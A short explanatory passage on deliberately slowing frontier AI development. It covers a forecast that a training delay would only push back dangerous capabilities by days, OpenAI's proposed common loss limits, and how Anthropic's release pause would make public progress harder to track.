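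These steps are small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and a delay at one company doesn't stop the others. OpenAI's proposal for common limits on loss would go much further, because it could stop loss from falling below an agreed number. But when OpenAI published it, no other developer was known to have agreed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

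Deliberate slowing would also make progress harder to measure. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. If the pause lasts, anyone who tracks only public models will record a slowdown, even if Anthropic's internal models keep improving as fast as before.
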